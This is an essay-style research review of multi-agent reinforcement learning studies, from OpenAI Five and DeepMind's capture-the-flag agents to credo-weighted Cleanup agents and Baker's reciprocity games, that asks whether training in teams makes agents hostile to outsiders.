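The agents' behaviour towards Roshan depended on whether fighting it had helped or harmed them in training. Early on, it beat them so easily that they learned never to go near it. They would have kept avoiding it even after they became strong enough to win, so OpenAI set its health at random in each training game, sometimes close to zero, so that they could learn that killing it was worthwhile. OpenAI would not have needed to do this if the agents had simply learned to attack anything outside their team.

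Killing a neutral creature for gold is resource-seeking, like robbing the trader for his loot. OpenAI Five saw neutral units in its training matches, so its input for "neutral" was trained, and it learned when those units were worth killing. If a developer added a harmless stranger and labelled it neutral, the agent might well attack it because it expected gold, not out of hostility towards outsiders.

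### Matches against people

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items. Hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42. But 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned, sometimes before the fighting had begun. OpenAI counted these as wins because its agents never quit. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or about 99.0 per cent, so excluding them hardly changes the conclusion that the agents were very good at the game.

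### Playing alongside people

At the final event in April 2019, OpenAI put people and agents on the same team. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that well-known Dota 2 figures played in teams that each included three agents. OpenAI had trained the agents only with copies of themselves as teammates. OpenAI wrote that it had considered a mixed match for the previous year's tournament, but had assumed it would require special training. It was surprised by how well the agents did without any.

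The commentator Sheever, who played in one of these teams, said afterwards that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a hero controlled by an agent. Other testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by their teammates and enjoyed playing with them. The public played 35,466 cooperative games during Arena, according to totals reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so the agents could not have learned to cooperate with people during it.

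This is reasonable evidence that the agents would work with unfamiliar teammates, since they cooperated with at least some players who played differently from copies of themselves. But they may never have noticed the difference. None of the inputs that Berner and colleagues list shows whether a person or a network controls a hero, so an agent could detect a human teammate only from the way the hero moved and fought. The same network also played against people in the competitive games that weekend. Whether people were its teammates or opponents depended only on the team label.

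The evidence is weaker on how well the agents cooperated. OpenAI was describing its own product, and it published neither a win rate for the cooperative games nor any measure of how the agents treated their human partners. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggested in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that teams of humans and agents in Dota 2 and capture the flag may have succeeded because the agents were individually strong rather than because they coordinated with people.

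"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" points out that self-play prepares an agent better for opponents than for partners. An agent benefits when an opponent plays worse than expected. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. When a partner makes a mistake, both lose. In another example, an agent tries for a joint reward of 8 but gets 1 because its human partner doesn't do their part.

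To test this, Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players make and deliver onion soup and receive the same reward for each one. They trained some agents only with other agents and others with a model of human play learned from recordings. They then paired every agent with a second human model, built from separate recordings. The agents trained only with other agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the human model. Agents trained with a model of human play did much better with it. The pattern was the same with real participants, but weaker.

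The result suggests another explanation for Viper's sacrifice. An agent used to playing with copies of itself might enter a dangerous fight because it expects its partner to follow at once. If the partner hesitates, the agent dies, which can look like devotion to the partner. Sheever gave a similar account, saying that the agent seemed to assume she knew what she was doing when she didn't.

The poor coordination in the cooking game means that an agent could accept a new teammate fully and still be a bad partner. This is different from hostility, and the game had no outsiders to be hostile to. Later researchers treated cooperation with people as a separate problem. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) notes that AI systems for games like Dota 2 had mostly focused on competing against humans. It describes agents for a similar game, Honor of Kings,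 that exchange simple commands with their human teammates, and reports that they worked reasonably well with different numbers of people at different skill levels.

### What nobody measured

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that Arena was a test of whether people could find a reliable way to beat the agents (*OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*). OpenAI's published accounts of the project don't describe any test of how the agents would treat a bystander or behave in a game where both sides could gain.

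Such a test would have been awkward to run. The network took in about 16,000 numbers describing a Dota 2 match and could respond only with Dota 2 commands, so nobody could simply move it to another game. Even within Dota 2, its inputs had places for five heroes on each team and none for a hero on neither team.

OpenAI could still have used the neutral creatures to test for hostility to outsiders. It already varied Roshan's health from one game to the next, and it could have added harmless creatures that gave no gold or experience. The agents would have needed a way to learn that these creatures were worthless, since otherwise they might have attacked only because they expected gold. If they had kept attacking even when it wasted time and health, but less often as those losses grew, that would have been some evidence of hostility.

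## Capture the flag and football: cooperation learned with changing teammates

OpenAI Five's heroes trained alongside copies of the same network, whereas DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents trained with teammates that had learned separately and changed from match to match. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described these agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which the journal Science published in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. These older agents are still useful evidence because their rewards changed during training and DeepMind recorded how.

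The game is a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents with a disc-firing gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay, so it loses time and position but suffers no lasting damage.

### How the agents trained

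Each agent saw the game through a first-person view on a screen, as a person would, and had no separate channel for talking to its teammate. The maps were randomly generated, so agents couldn't memorise a route.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games, mostly in two-against-two matches with one another. For each match, the system picked one agent at random and three others of roughly similar skill, then randomly split the four into a red team and a blue team.

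Each player takes 4,500 actions in a match, but the match produces only one result. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. DeepMind therefore gave each agent an internal reward, a set of weights on 13 game events. The table shows some of these events and the points that Quake III Arena normally awards for them.

| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Standard Quake points |
|---|---|---|
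| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who doesn't | + | 1 |
| Opponent tags the agent | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |

The list includes a teammate's successes with the flag but not a teammate being tagged, so an agent could learn to protect its teammate only if doing so led to other rewards.

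DeepMind chose whether each reward weight was positive or negative, gave the weights random starting sizes and adjusted them through an evolutionary method called population-based training. From time to time, the system compared two agents by estimating whether two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If one was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network and reward weights. Each copied reward weight then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. Changes of this size could not turn a positive weight negative, so agents always earned something for tagging opponents, although the amount could change.

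Each agent therefore learned to collect its internal reward within matches, while evolution across matches kept the weights and networks that won.

Winning was not one of the 13 events, so the algorithm that adjusted an agent's network never rewarded it for winning. The algorithm also discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step. At 15 steps a second, a flag capture 30 seconds away counted for about 1 per cent of its full value, while the reward for a successful tag arrived immediately.

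### Why the reward for tagging doubled

Early in training, the agents' internal rewards put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Of all the findings about trained game teams, this one comes closest to showing that agents can learn to find harm rewarding. The reward for tagging rose through an evolutionary process that selected agents for winning, not because DeepMind raised it.

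In the first step of Macé and colleagues' argument about spite, hurting others becomes a stand-in for reward. This happened almost literally here. Jaderberg and colleagues call the internal reward a proxy for winning, and the learning algorithm trained the agents only on this proxy. A tag in the last second of a hopeless match earned as much reward as a similar tag that saved the game. On this reading, selection for victory made the agents keener to tag opponents.

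Alternatively, tagging may have become a better proxy for winning as the agents improved. Beginners can't find the enemy flag, so a reward for picking it up helps them learn to find it. Once everyone can find it, matches depend more on stopping the other side, and a player makes a flag carrier drop the flag by tagging it. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation, since they defended their own base more often towards the end of training, as the penalty for enemy captures rose.

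The second reading better explains the timing and why the two weights rose together, but it doesn't refute the first. People probably evolved a taste for sugar because sugary food helped them survive, and they still eat sweets when they don't need the energy. Similarly, evolution could have raised the reward for tagging because tagging helped agents win matches, and the agents could have learned to tag even when it didn't help them win.

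In describing the doubling, Jaderberg and colleagues don't separate tags on flag carriers from tags on other opponents. Defence would easily explain a higher reward for tagging carriers. It would be more worrying if the reward rose for tagging any opponent, although sending an opponent back to base is often useful even when it has no flag.

Part of the rise may also be due to chance. Four increases of 20 per cent are enough to double a weight, and when an agent copies a stronger rival, it takes both the rival's network and its reward weights. A high weight on tagging could therefore spread just because a strong agent happened to have it.

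The tagging reward was for the act itself, regardless of how much the opponent lost. The penalty for enemy captures was closer to a negative weight on opponents' welfare, since it counted their gain as the agent's loss, though in capture the flag it really is. The matches had no bystanders, so neither the reward nor the penalty applied to them.

Other evidence suggests that the agents used their weapons as tools. In a later test, DeepMind trained agents that saw the game about a quarter of a second late, to match human reaction times. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that these agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Strong human players won only 21 per cent of their games against them. So the agents won without tagging unusually often, though the number of tags doesn't show what they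 would have given up to tag an opponent. According to Smithsonian Magazine, agents also shot their own teammates in the back to exploit a bug that gave them a burst of speed, which is not evidence that they disliked their teammates.

DeepMind also tested the agents on "fetch", in which two copies of an agent collect flags with no opponents on the map. Agents trained on capture the flag scored an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the game's scripted bots and 44 for agents trained only on fetch. So the agents trained on capture the flag could still work together without opponents, but the test could not measure hostility because there was nobody to harm.

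DeepMind could have made the capture-the-flag experiment more informative by adding a harmless bystander that agents could tag only by going out of their way. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* cautioned at the time that skill at a video game won't necessarily carry over to other uses, and the same uncertainty applies to any bad habits the agents picked up.

### When a teammate becomes an opponent

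When four players split into two pairs at random, any two of them are opponents in two-thirds of their matches on average. An agent that always protected the same player would therefore usually be protecting an opponent. Always favouring one colour would work no better, because an agent might play for red in one match and blue in the next.

As in Dota 2, shuffling the teams gave agents no reason to develop lasting loyalties or grudges. Selection also acted on individual agents rather than permanent teams, whereas many evolutionary models of conflict use group selection. But the schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments discriminated against a group that the experimenters had only just invented, so agents with no permanent enemies may still be hostile to their current ones.

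Following teammates less also doesn't necessarily mean being less loyal to them. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around the map, but by the end they had mostly stopped. DeepMind's explanation is that they had learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who split up can attack one base while defending the other.

Changing partners may help cooperation in other settings too. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet repeatedly, and each gains in the short run by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained with a varied mix of partners learned to cooperate in this game. A critical factor was having to work out what kind of player a partner was from its behaviour. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping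 Cooperation* (2026) found that telling agents who their partners were could hinder cooperation. Agents could then learn to treat each partner differently, and cooperative agents had to learn to retaliate against each cheat separately. Neither game had teams, but both results suggest that agents may learn more general rules for dealing with others when they can't rely on knowing their partners.

### Human teammates and opponents

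DeepMind invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to play in tournaments with and against the agents. It mixed people and agents at random, did not tell the players which kind of agent they were playing with, and did not let them communicate. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents.

Even experts found the agents hard to beat. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers who could talk to each other won 25 per cent of their games and drew 6.3 per cent. They did better when the map stayed the same. After six hours on one complicated map, they won consistently by charting the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. The agents evidently did not change their habits when opponents exploited them.

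In the tournaments, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even these mixed teams won only about 5 per cent of such games. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met, including people. The result supports that claim only weakly, because the agent on the mixed team could have won most of those games by itself. Carroll and colleagues raised this objection to human-agent results of this kind.

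In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to DeepMind's 2019 account. The result is hard to interpret without details of the questions, and a teammate who keeps bringing back flags probably seems collaborative whatever its motives. Still, the agents' training had clearly not made them treat human teammates as outsiders.

### Football without a reward for passing

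In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used a similar method to train agents to play two-against-two football in a physics simulation. They trained 32 agents and drew four at random for each match, so teammates in one match again became opponents in others. A match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The agents received rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding. To help the agents early in training, Liu and colleagues added small rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. None of these rewards was specifically for passing or other teamwork, and the reward for moving towards the ball encouraged both teammates to chase it. Evolution adjusted the weights of the rewards according to which agents won.

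At first the players chased the ball. As training went on, the weight on chasing fell, teammates spread out across the pitch, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. To test whether the passes were deliberate, Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball and placed two opponents in front of it and a teammate to its left or right. In 100 trials for each side, an early version of the agent completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other. A later version completed 76 and 56, respectively.

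Liu and colleagues also measured how much a player's choice of action shifted when they changed one part of what it observed, such as its teammate's position. The ball mattered most. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, and players came to depend on it earlier in training. This shows that players used information about their teammates, but an entirely selfish player would do the same if a pass made its side more likely to score.

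The football agents also help to explain the doubled rewards in capture the flag. Early in training, evolution reduced the penalty for conceding a goal almost to zero, then raised it again as the agents learned to defend. Liu and colleagues had switched off physical contact between players, so the penalty rose even though players could not hurt each other directly. This makes the rising penalty for enemy captures in capture the flag look like an ordinary stage in learning a competitive game. The football results are less helpful for explaining the tagging reward, which has no equivalent in this version of football.

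In both studies, agents dropped rewards and habits that no longer helped them win, such as chasing the ball or following a teammate. Any preference for tagging might also have faded if, with more training, tagging had begun to hurt their chances of winning. But once training stops, agents keep their habits even if those habits become useless or harmful.

### Teams of four-legged robots

Robots have since played a version of this game outside simulation. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) first taught simulated four-legged robots to walk, dribble and kick. They then trained a separate network to choose between these skills in matches with one or two attackers against a single defender. Attackers and defenders took turns to learn, each playing against a collection of the other side's earlier versions. Finally,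 the researchers installed the networks on real robots.

The attackers received no reward for coordination, but they learned to pass when a defender closed in and to run with the ball when that worked better. In one simulated match, an attacker waited to draw the defender towards it while its teammate moved into position for a pass. In another, an attacker stood in the defender's path so that its teammate could get the ball past.

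Unlike the capture-the-flag agents, the robots did not change sides. All attackers shared one network and the defender used another, so attackers met defenders only as opponents. This training would not correct an attacker that had learned to treat defenders as enemies in all circumstances, but nobody tested whether any attacker had learned this.

Su and colleagues, however, included a protection for both sides. Robots lost a little reward for getting too close to any other robot, and a hand-written rule stopped them from walking into a predicted collision. They still learned to block and intercept. At least in this simple game, developers could discourage physical harm to opponents without removing the robots' ability to compete. Using a penalty and a rule is safer than hoping that robots will come to care about their opponents' welfare, but a penalty of this sort covers only the harms its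 designers thought of.

In a match on a real pitch, a person replaced one attacker, and the robot passed to its human teammate, who scored. This is a single example, and Su and colleagues give no success rate for human partners. The network received its teammate's position through one set of inputs and its opponents' positions through another, so it treated a person in the teammate's place as a teammate. It had no inputs for someone who was neither a teammate nor an opponent.

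The robots' skill also depended on familiar conditions. In simulation, the attackers won 89.2 per cent of games against a simple defender that always chased the ball. When Su and colleagues started the attackers from a wider area than in training, their win rate fell to 68.9 per cent. If a change in starting positions matters this much, the robots' good behaviour during matches is weak evidence of how they would treat an entirely new kind of participant.

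### Do aggressive teams win?

If competition rewards hostility, aggressive agents should do well in it. Rajbhandari, Dasgupta and Sofge (2025), in *Transformer Guided Coevolution*, seem at first to offer a direct test. They studied a simulated game of capture the flag between pairs of robot boats, and built a system called BERTeam that learns which agents to put together in a team. To describe the agents, they scored each one's aggression as

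(1 + 2 × captures + 1.5 × grabs + times tagged) / (1 + opponents tagged).

The aggression score measures whether an agent plays in attack or defence, not whether it is hostile. An agent that picks up the enemy flag once, captures it and gets tagged once along the way scores 5.5. An agent that tags four opponents and does nothing else scores 0.2. Tagging opponents lowers the score, so an agent that spends the whole match tagging them counts as the least aggressive.

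Rajbhandari and colleagues first tested hand-written agents. The best team combined a fast attacker with a defender and had a rating of 1,388, compared with an average of 1,000. A team of two fast attackers came second with 1,337. As such ratings are usually interpreted, the first team would win about 57 per cent of games against the second, so its advantage was small. The top seven teams all included the fast attacker.

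They then trained 50 agents with the same reward. Fourteen became attackers and 36 became defenders, and neither kind was clearly better. The same reward produced two quite different styles of play, which is a reason not to infer an agent's character from its reward alone.

BERTeam chose one attacker and one defender about 75 per cent of the time, two attackers about 20 per cent of the time, and almost never two defenders. Random selection would have produced about 40 per cent mixed teams, 8 per cent with two attackers and 52 per cent with two defenders. The best team of trained agents, which was also the single team BERTeam chose most often, had two attackers. Aggressive teams can win this game, but only because winning requires a player to go and get the flag.

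A researcher could instead measure hostility in capture the flag by recording how often an agent tags opponents who are far from both flags, even when the detour means its team misses a chance to score.

Even simple counts of attacks need careful interpretation. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) compares a team controlled by a language model with teams trained by reinforcement learning in a combat game. In matches against one of the trained teams, the language model's team did an average of 157 points of damage, while the trained team did 1,510. Two or more of the trained agents did damage at the same moment about 43 times per game, while the language model's team did so 1.4 times. Against the benchmark's main group of opponents, the language model chose not to attack in 94.7 per cent of its valid replies.

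The language model's poor play explains this difference more simply than the idea that it was peaceful and the trained teams had become violent. Almost all its moves went in just two directions, and its agents often died in their own zone, which gave the enemy extra points. Its failure to attack is therefore no evidence of goodwill. The trained teams had learned that attacking together wins this game.

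## Learning agents given teams in games where everyone can gain

In capture the flag, attacking an opponent usually helps the attacker's own team, so an agent rarely loses anything by being hostile. In mixed-motive games, hostility can hurt the attacker's team too. Suppose two teams pick fruit in the same orchard, and the fruit grows only while somebody keeps the irrigation ditch clear. A team that drives away the other team's ditch-clearer will soon have less fruit of its own. An indifferent agent would therefore leave the ditch-clearer alone, but a hostile one might still attack. Mixed-motive games are also common, at least in theory. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) cites a classification in which 80.6 per cent of two-player games are mixed-motive.

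These games are imperfect tests of hostility because agents can often hurt others by doing nothing. An agent that never clears the ditch may be hostile, or it may just prefer picking fruit.

### Weighing self, team and everyone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, put learning agents into teams that were not in zero-sum competition. They gave each agent a "credo", which is a set of three weights that add up to 1. The agent's reward was

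R = ψI + φT + ωS,

where I is what the agent itself earned, T is the average earned by its team and S is the average earned by everyone. An agent with ψ = 1 is fully self-focused, one with φ = 1 is fully team-focused and one with ω = 1 is fully system-focused.

A credo shares rewards much as team spirit did in Dota 2, but it never subtracts what outsiders earn. With six agents, each point an outsider earns adds ω/6 to an agent's reward, and ω/6 is never below zero. These experiments can therefore show what agents learn when their reward ignores or includes outsiders' earnings, but not when agents are rewarded for outsiders' losses.

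In the first experiment, 25 agents in five equal teams played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Cooperating took 1 point from an agent and gave its partner 5, while defecting changed neither score. Agents could see a partner's team but not its identity or past behaviour, so they could treat teams differently but couldn't repay individuals.

Self-focused agents quickly learned to defect against everyone, and system-focused agents learned to cooperate with everyone. When a team-focused agent cooperates with a teammate, the team loses 1 point and gains 5, so the average over its five members rises by 0.8. When it cooperates with an outsider, the team only loses 1 point, so the average falls by 0.2. A team-focused agent's best policy in any single round is therefore to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. The team-focused agents learned to cooperate with teammates,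 but almost all of them also learned to cooperate with outsiders.

Radke and colleagues suggest that rewards became less erratic when shared, and that the strong rewards from cooperating with teammates favoured cooperation in general. An agent may also have struggled to notice a loss of 0.2 among the results of its teammates' games. Four in five partners were outsiders, so an agent that ignored team labels and cooperated with everyone would have broken even on average, gaining 0.8 with one partner in five and losing 0.2 with each of the other four.

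The researchers also varied the cost of cooperating, c, and the chance of meeting a teammate, ν, while keeping the benefit, b, at 5. They calculated that a fully team-focused agent that doesn't know its partner's team should cooperate only if ν is above 2c/(b + c), which was true in one of their nine settings. Their formula counts the full cost of helping an outsider but only half the net gain from helping a teammate. If we spread both over the whole team, as the actual reward did, the threshold is c/b, and the agent should cooperate in two settings and break even in a third. In practice, fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine.

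This gives some support to the hopeful answer that cooperation learned inside a team can spread to outsiders. The agents' choices looked like goodwill, since they gave up one of their team's points to give an outsider 5, but they may just have failed to learn a small distinction. Cooperation fell when helping meant giving up 3 points, which fits both explanations, because a larger loss gives even a well-disposed agent more reason to stop and is also easier to learn from. The only way to harm anyone in the game was to withhold help, so an indifferent agent and a hostile one would have looked the same.

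### Cleaning a river together

The second experiment used Cleanup, a game much like the orchard example. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but waste builds up in a nearby river, and apples stop growing if it gets too dirty. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent scores more by picking apples while another agent cleans.

Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two, with teammates shown in the same colour. They tried 21 credos and repeated each experiment eight times. The table shows results for four credos. The last three columns, calculated from the formula, show how much one point earned by each party adds to an agent's reward.

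| Credo (self, team, everyone) | Average reward per agent | Own point | Teammate's point | Each outsider's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

Fully self-focused agents did worst. But agents that shared all their reward with everyone did about 25 per cent worse than agents that kept a fifth for themselves and shared the rest. Four of the five best credos (ways of weighting rewards) put most of the weight on the team, and two of those four gave outsiders no weight.

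The difference came from how the agents divided the work. The best arrangement was two cleaners and four pickers. When everyone shared everything, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked, because the cleaners received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to switch. Adding a little self-interest led two of the cleaners to pick apples instead. With a team weight of 0.8, two of the teams each had one cleaner and one picker, and both members of the third team picked apples.

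The members of the third team never cleaned, but they earned more than the agents who cleaned the river for them. Suppose every picker collects 100 apples and the credo is 0.2 for self and 0.8 for team. Each member of the third team gets 100 points, while in each of the other two teams the picker gets 60 and the cleaner 40. The cleaners did not need any goodwill towards outsiders to accept this, since they could not clean the river for their teammate without also cleaning it for everyone else.

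Cleanup therefore shows that agents can help outsiders even when outsiders' gains don't count towards their reward, provided that both depend on the same resource. It doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if they could have kept the apples for their own team. The agents could also punish others with a beam, but Radke and colleagues don't report how often the agents used it or on whom.

### Agents that adjust their own weights

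*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) let agents change their own credos. Each agent had one policy for playing Cleanup and a second that could shift the credo's weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes. The second policy learned from the reward the first collected. Because agents could have different credos, each put part of its reward into a pool for its team and a pool for all agents, and drew from each pool in proportion to the weight it placed on that group.

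All six agents started fully system-focused. By the end of training, their average reward was 320, compared with 264 for agents whose credos stayed fixed at that setting. In this newer version of the software, the fixed agents settled on three cleaners and three pickers, whereas the original study had found four and two. In the trial that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, one cleaner became more focused on itself and its team and then switched to picking apples, which produced the better arrangement.

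The agents in that trial ended up with different credos, and several still shared a large part of their earnings with everyone. Agents that can choose their own weights evidently don't always stop sharing with outsiders. But the results come from only four preliminary trials, and all the agents began by sharing everything. The weights also couldn't fall below zero, so the agents couldn't come to value an outsider's loss.

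### Learning who is a friend

In all these experiments, the team labels were fixed and reliable. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead trained agents that were often uncertain who was on their side. At the start of each episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups, some with only one member. Within each group, it randomly set how much each agent's reward depended on the others' earnings. For example, Alice's reward might be 0.6 times her own earnings plus 0.4 times Bob's, while Bob's reward depended almost entirely on his own earnings. Each agent received a noisy reading of these numbers and was told how noisy it was. One agent might get a nearly exact reading while its partner got a very noisy one.

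Baker reasoned that an agent that can't tell whether another agent is a friend has to judge it by its behaviour. He tested the trained agents in the original games, without shared rewards or noise, so any cooperation had to come from what they had learned.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own earnings learned to always defect. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with each other but defected against a program that always defected. This result required the two players to have different levels of uncertainty. If both received the same noisy reading, they learned to defect. If their readings differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

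In one comparison, Baker made agents in the same group share rewards almost equally and told them exactly who was in their group, much as OpenAI did for the Dota 2 heroes at the end of training. These agents never learned to reciprocate. If the result carries over to larger games, agents trained in clearly labelled teams have little reason to learn to judge strangers by how they behave, and may judge them by their team label instead.

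*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which reinforcement learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate, provided they value future rewards enough relative to the immediate gain from cheating. So agents may not need shared rewards to cooperate, though Baker's selfish agents did not cooperate without them.

With three players, some of Baker's agents also learned to use reputation. An agent was more likely to defect against a player it had only watched if that player had cheated others. In a harder test, an agent first played with a cooperative partner and later met both that partner and a player that always defected. It cooperated more often with its earlier partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but its choices were far from perfect.

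### What happened to the agent left out

Baker next tested whether agents would form teams of their own. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, five agents repeatedly choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents trained only on their own earnings formed no lasting pairs and averaged 0 points. Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode. With five players, at least one agent is always without a partner, but it can sit out and lose nothing.

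Being left out was much worse in Oasis, a simulated world with three agents and enough food for only two. Each agent starts with 20 units of health and loses 1 at every step. It can eat, or it can attack a nearby agent and remove 5 units of that agent's health. An agent earns 1 point for each step it stays alive and loses 100 points when it dies. It then waits at the edge of the area for 100 steps before returning.

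Agents trained only on their own reward attacked without forming stable alliances, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly. In some versions of Baker's training, a single agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had evidently formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food. Even so, there were fewer deaths overall and the average reward was higher.

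This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents that learned to cooperate within a group also harming an outsider. The chance to stay alive by guarding the food was enough to make two agents exclude another. Baker had used only positive reward sharing, so no agent had ever earned anything from another's loss as such, and he did not tell the agents in the test whom to exclude.

But the pair gained from the harm, as in robbing the trader for his loot, because the excluded agent would have eaten food that the other two needed. The harm therefore isn't evidence of hostility. Baker could have tested for hostility by adding enough food for three. An agent can't attack and eat in the same step, so a pair that kept attacking would be giving up chances to eat in order to hurt an agent that no longer threatened its supply.

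Baker mentions that reputation emerged more reliably in later experiments with antisocial preferences, in which an agent's reward can fall when another's earnings rise. He gives no figures and does not describe how those agents treated outsiders. The result suggests that friendly training alone may not be enough to produce good social behaviour, because some exposure to hostile partners may help agents learn whom to trust.

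### Selection at two levels

Radke and Baker chose how rewards would be shared. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead used simulated evolution to set this, much as DeepMind did with the internal rewards in capture the flag.

Each agent had two neural networks, a policy network that chose its actions and a small reward network that gave it extra reward depending on how well it and the others were doing. For each match, the system drew five policies from a population of 50 and gave all five the same reward network. Policies spread through the population according to how much each one earned, and reward networks spread according to the total earned by all five players.

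The researchers tested this on Cleanup and on Harvest, in which apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many in one place. Agents without reward networks ended up earning nothing in Cleanup. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected for that agent's success, did not help there. Agents with shared networks, selected for the group's total reward, did about as well as when the system matched cooperators with each other. In Cleanup, the evolved network made agents find it rewarding when others earned reward.

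The groups were ranked against each other, like school classes by exam results, but they never met, so no agent could help or harm a member of another group. Each group also lasted for only one match. Wang and colleagues point out that their method differs from standard multi-level selection because the pairing of policies with reward networks keeps changing.

Agents could, however, harm members of their own group by "tagging" them, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the tagged player. A tag therefore lowered the group's total by 51 points, though the threat of one might deter overpicking. In Harvest, agents with the best version of the shared reward networks tagged less than agents with individual reward networks. Selection for the group's success apparently discouraged harm within it. The same selection could have favoured tagging rival groups if they had been within reach,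 since a reward network spreads by doing better than other networks, but the experiment offers no evidence either way.

Researchers also continue to design social motives by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that combining altruism with a preference for fairness increased cooperation in games where agents contribute to a common good.

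### Scarce food without teams, and rival groups that mostly got along

Agents in Oasis fought over food, but an older demonstration suggests that scarcity alone can cause such fighting, without a coalition. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform for training very large numbers of agents at once. In one of its games, Gathering, agents that had not been put into teams could eat food for reward or kill others to keep the food for themselves. They learned to rush for the food first, but when two of them came close, they tried to kill each other.

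In Battle, another MAgent game, two armies of hundreds of agents learned to surround enemies and use guerrilla tactics. Agents learned to attack each other in both games, though only Battle had teams. Zheng and colleagues give no attack rates for either game, so we can't tell whether teams made the agents more violent or only changed whom they attacked. An experimenter who finds that agents attack outsiders over food would need to run the same world without teams before attributing the attacks to group loyalty.

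Volkmer and Alsabah ran a comparison of this kind, though not with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022), they wrote the agents' possible behaviours by hand and gave them needs for food, safety, company, certainty and competence. At each step, an agent chose whichever behaviour best met its current needs. Agents also kept a score for everyone they met, from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. The simulation had three versions, each run nine times:

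| Version | Starting opinion of the other group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One group | None present | Some early fighting, after which agents mostly kept company in pairs |
| Two highly hostile groups | About −0.9 | More fighting, mostly aimed at the other group, but usually peaceful coexistence; friendly contact between groups in four runs |
| Two moderately hostile groups | About −0.5 | Less fighting than in the second version and friendly contact between groups in every run |

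Agents in the two-group versions also had more friends within their own group. Volkmer and Alsabah suggest that these agents met more of their own side because they had to move around more to find food and avoid the other group. This could explain the extra friendships without the agents uniting against an enemy, as people might.

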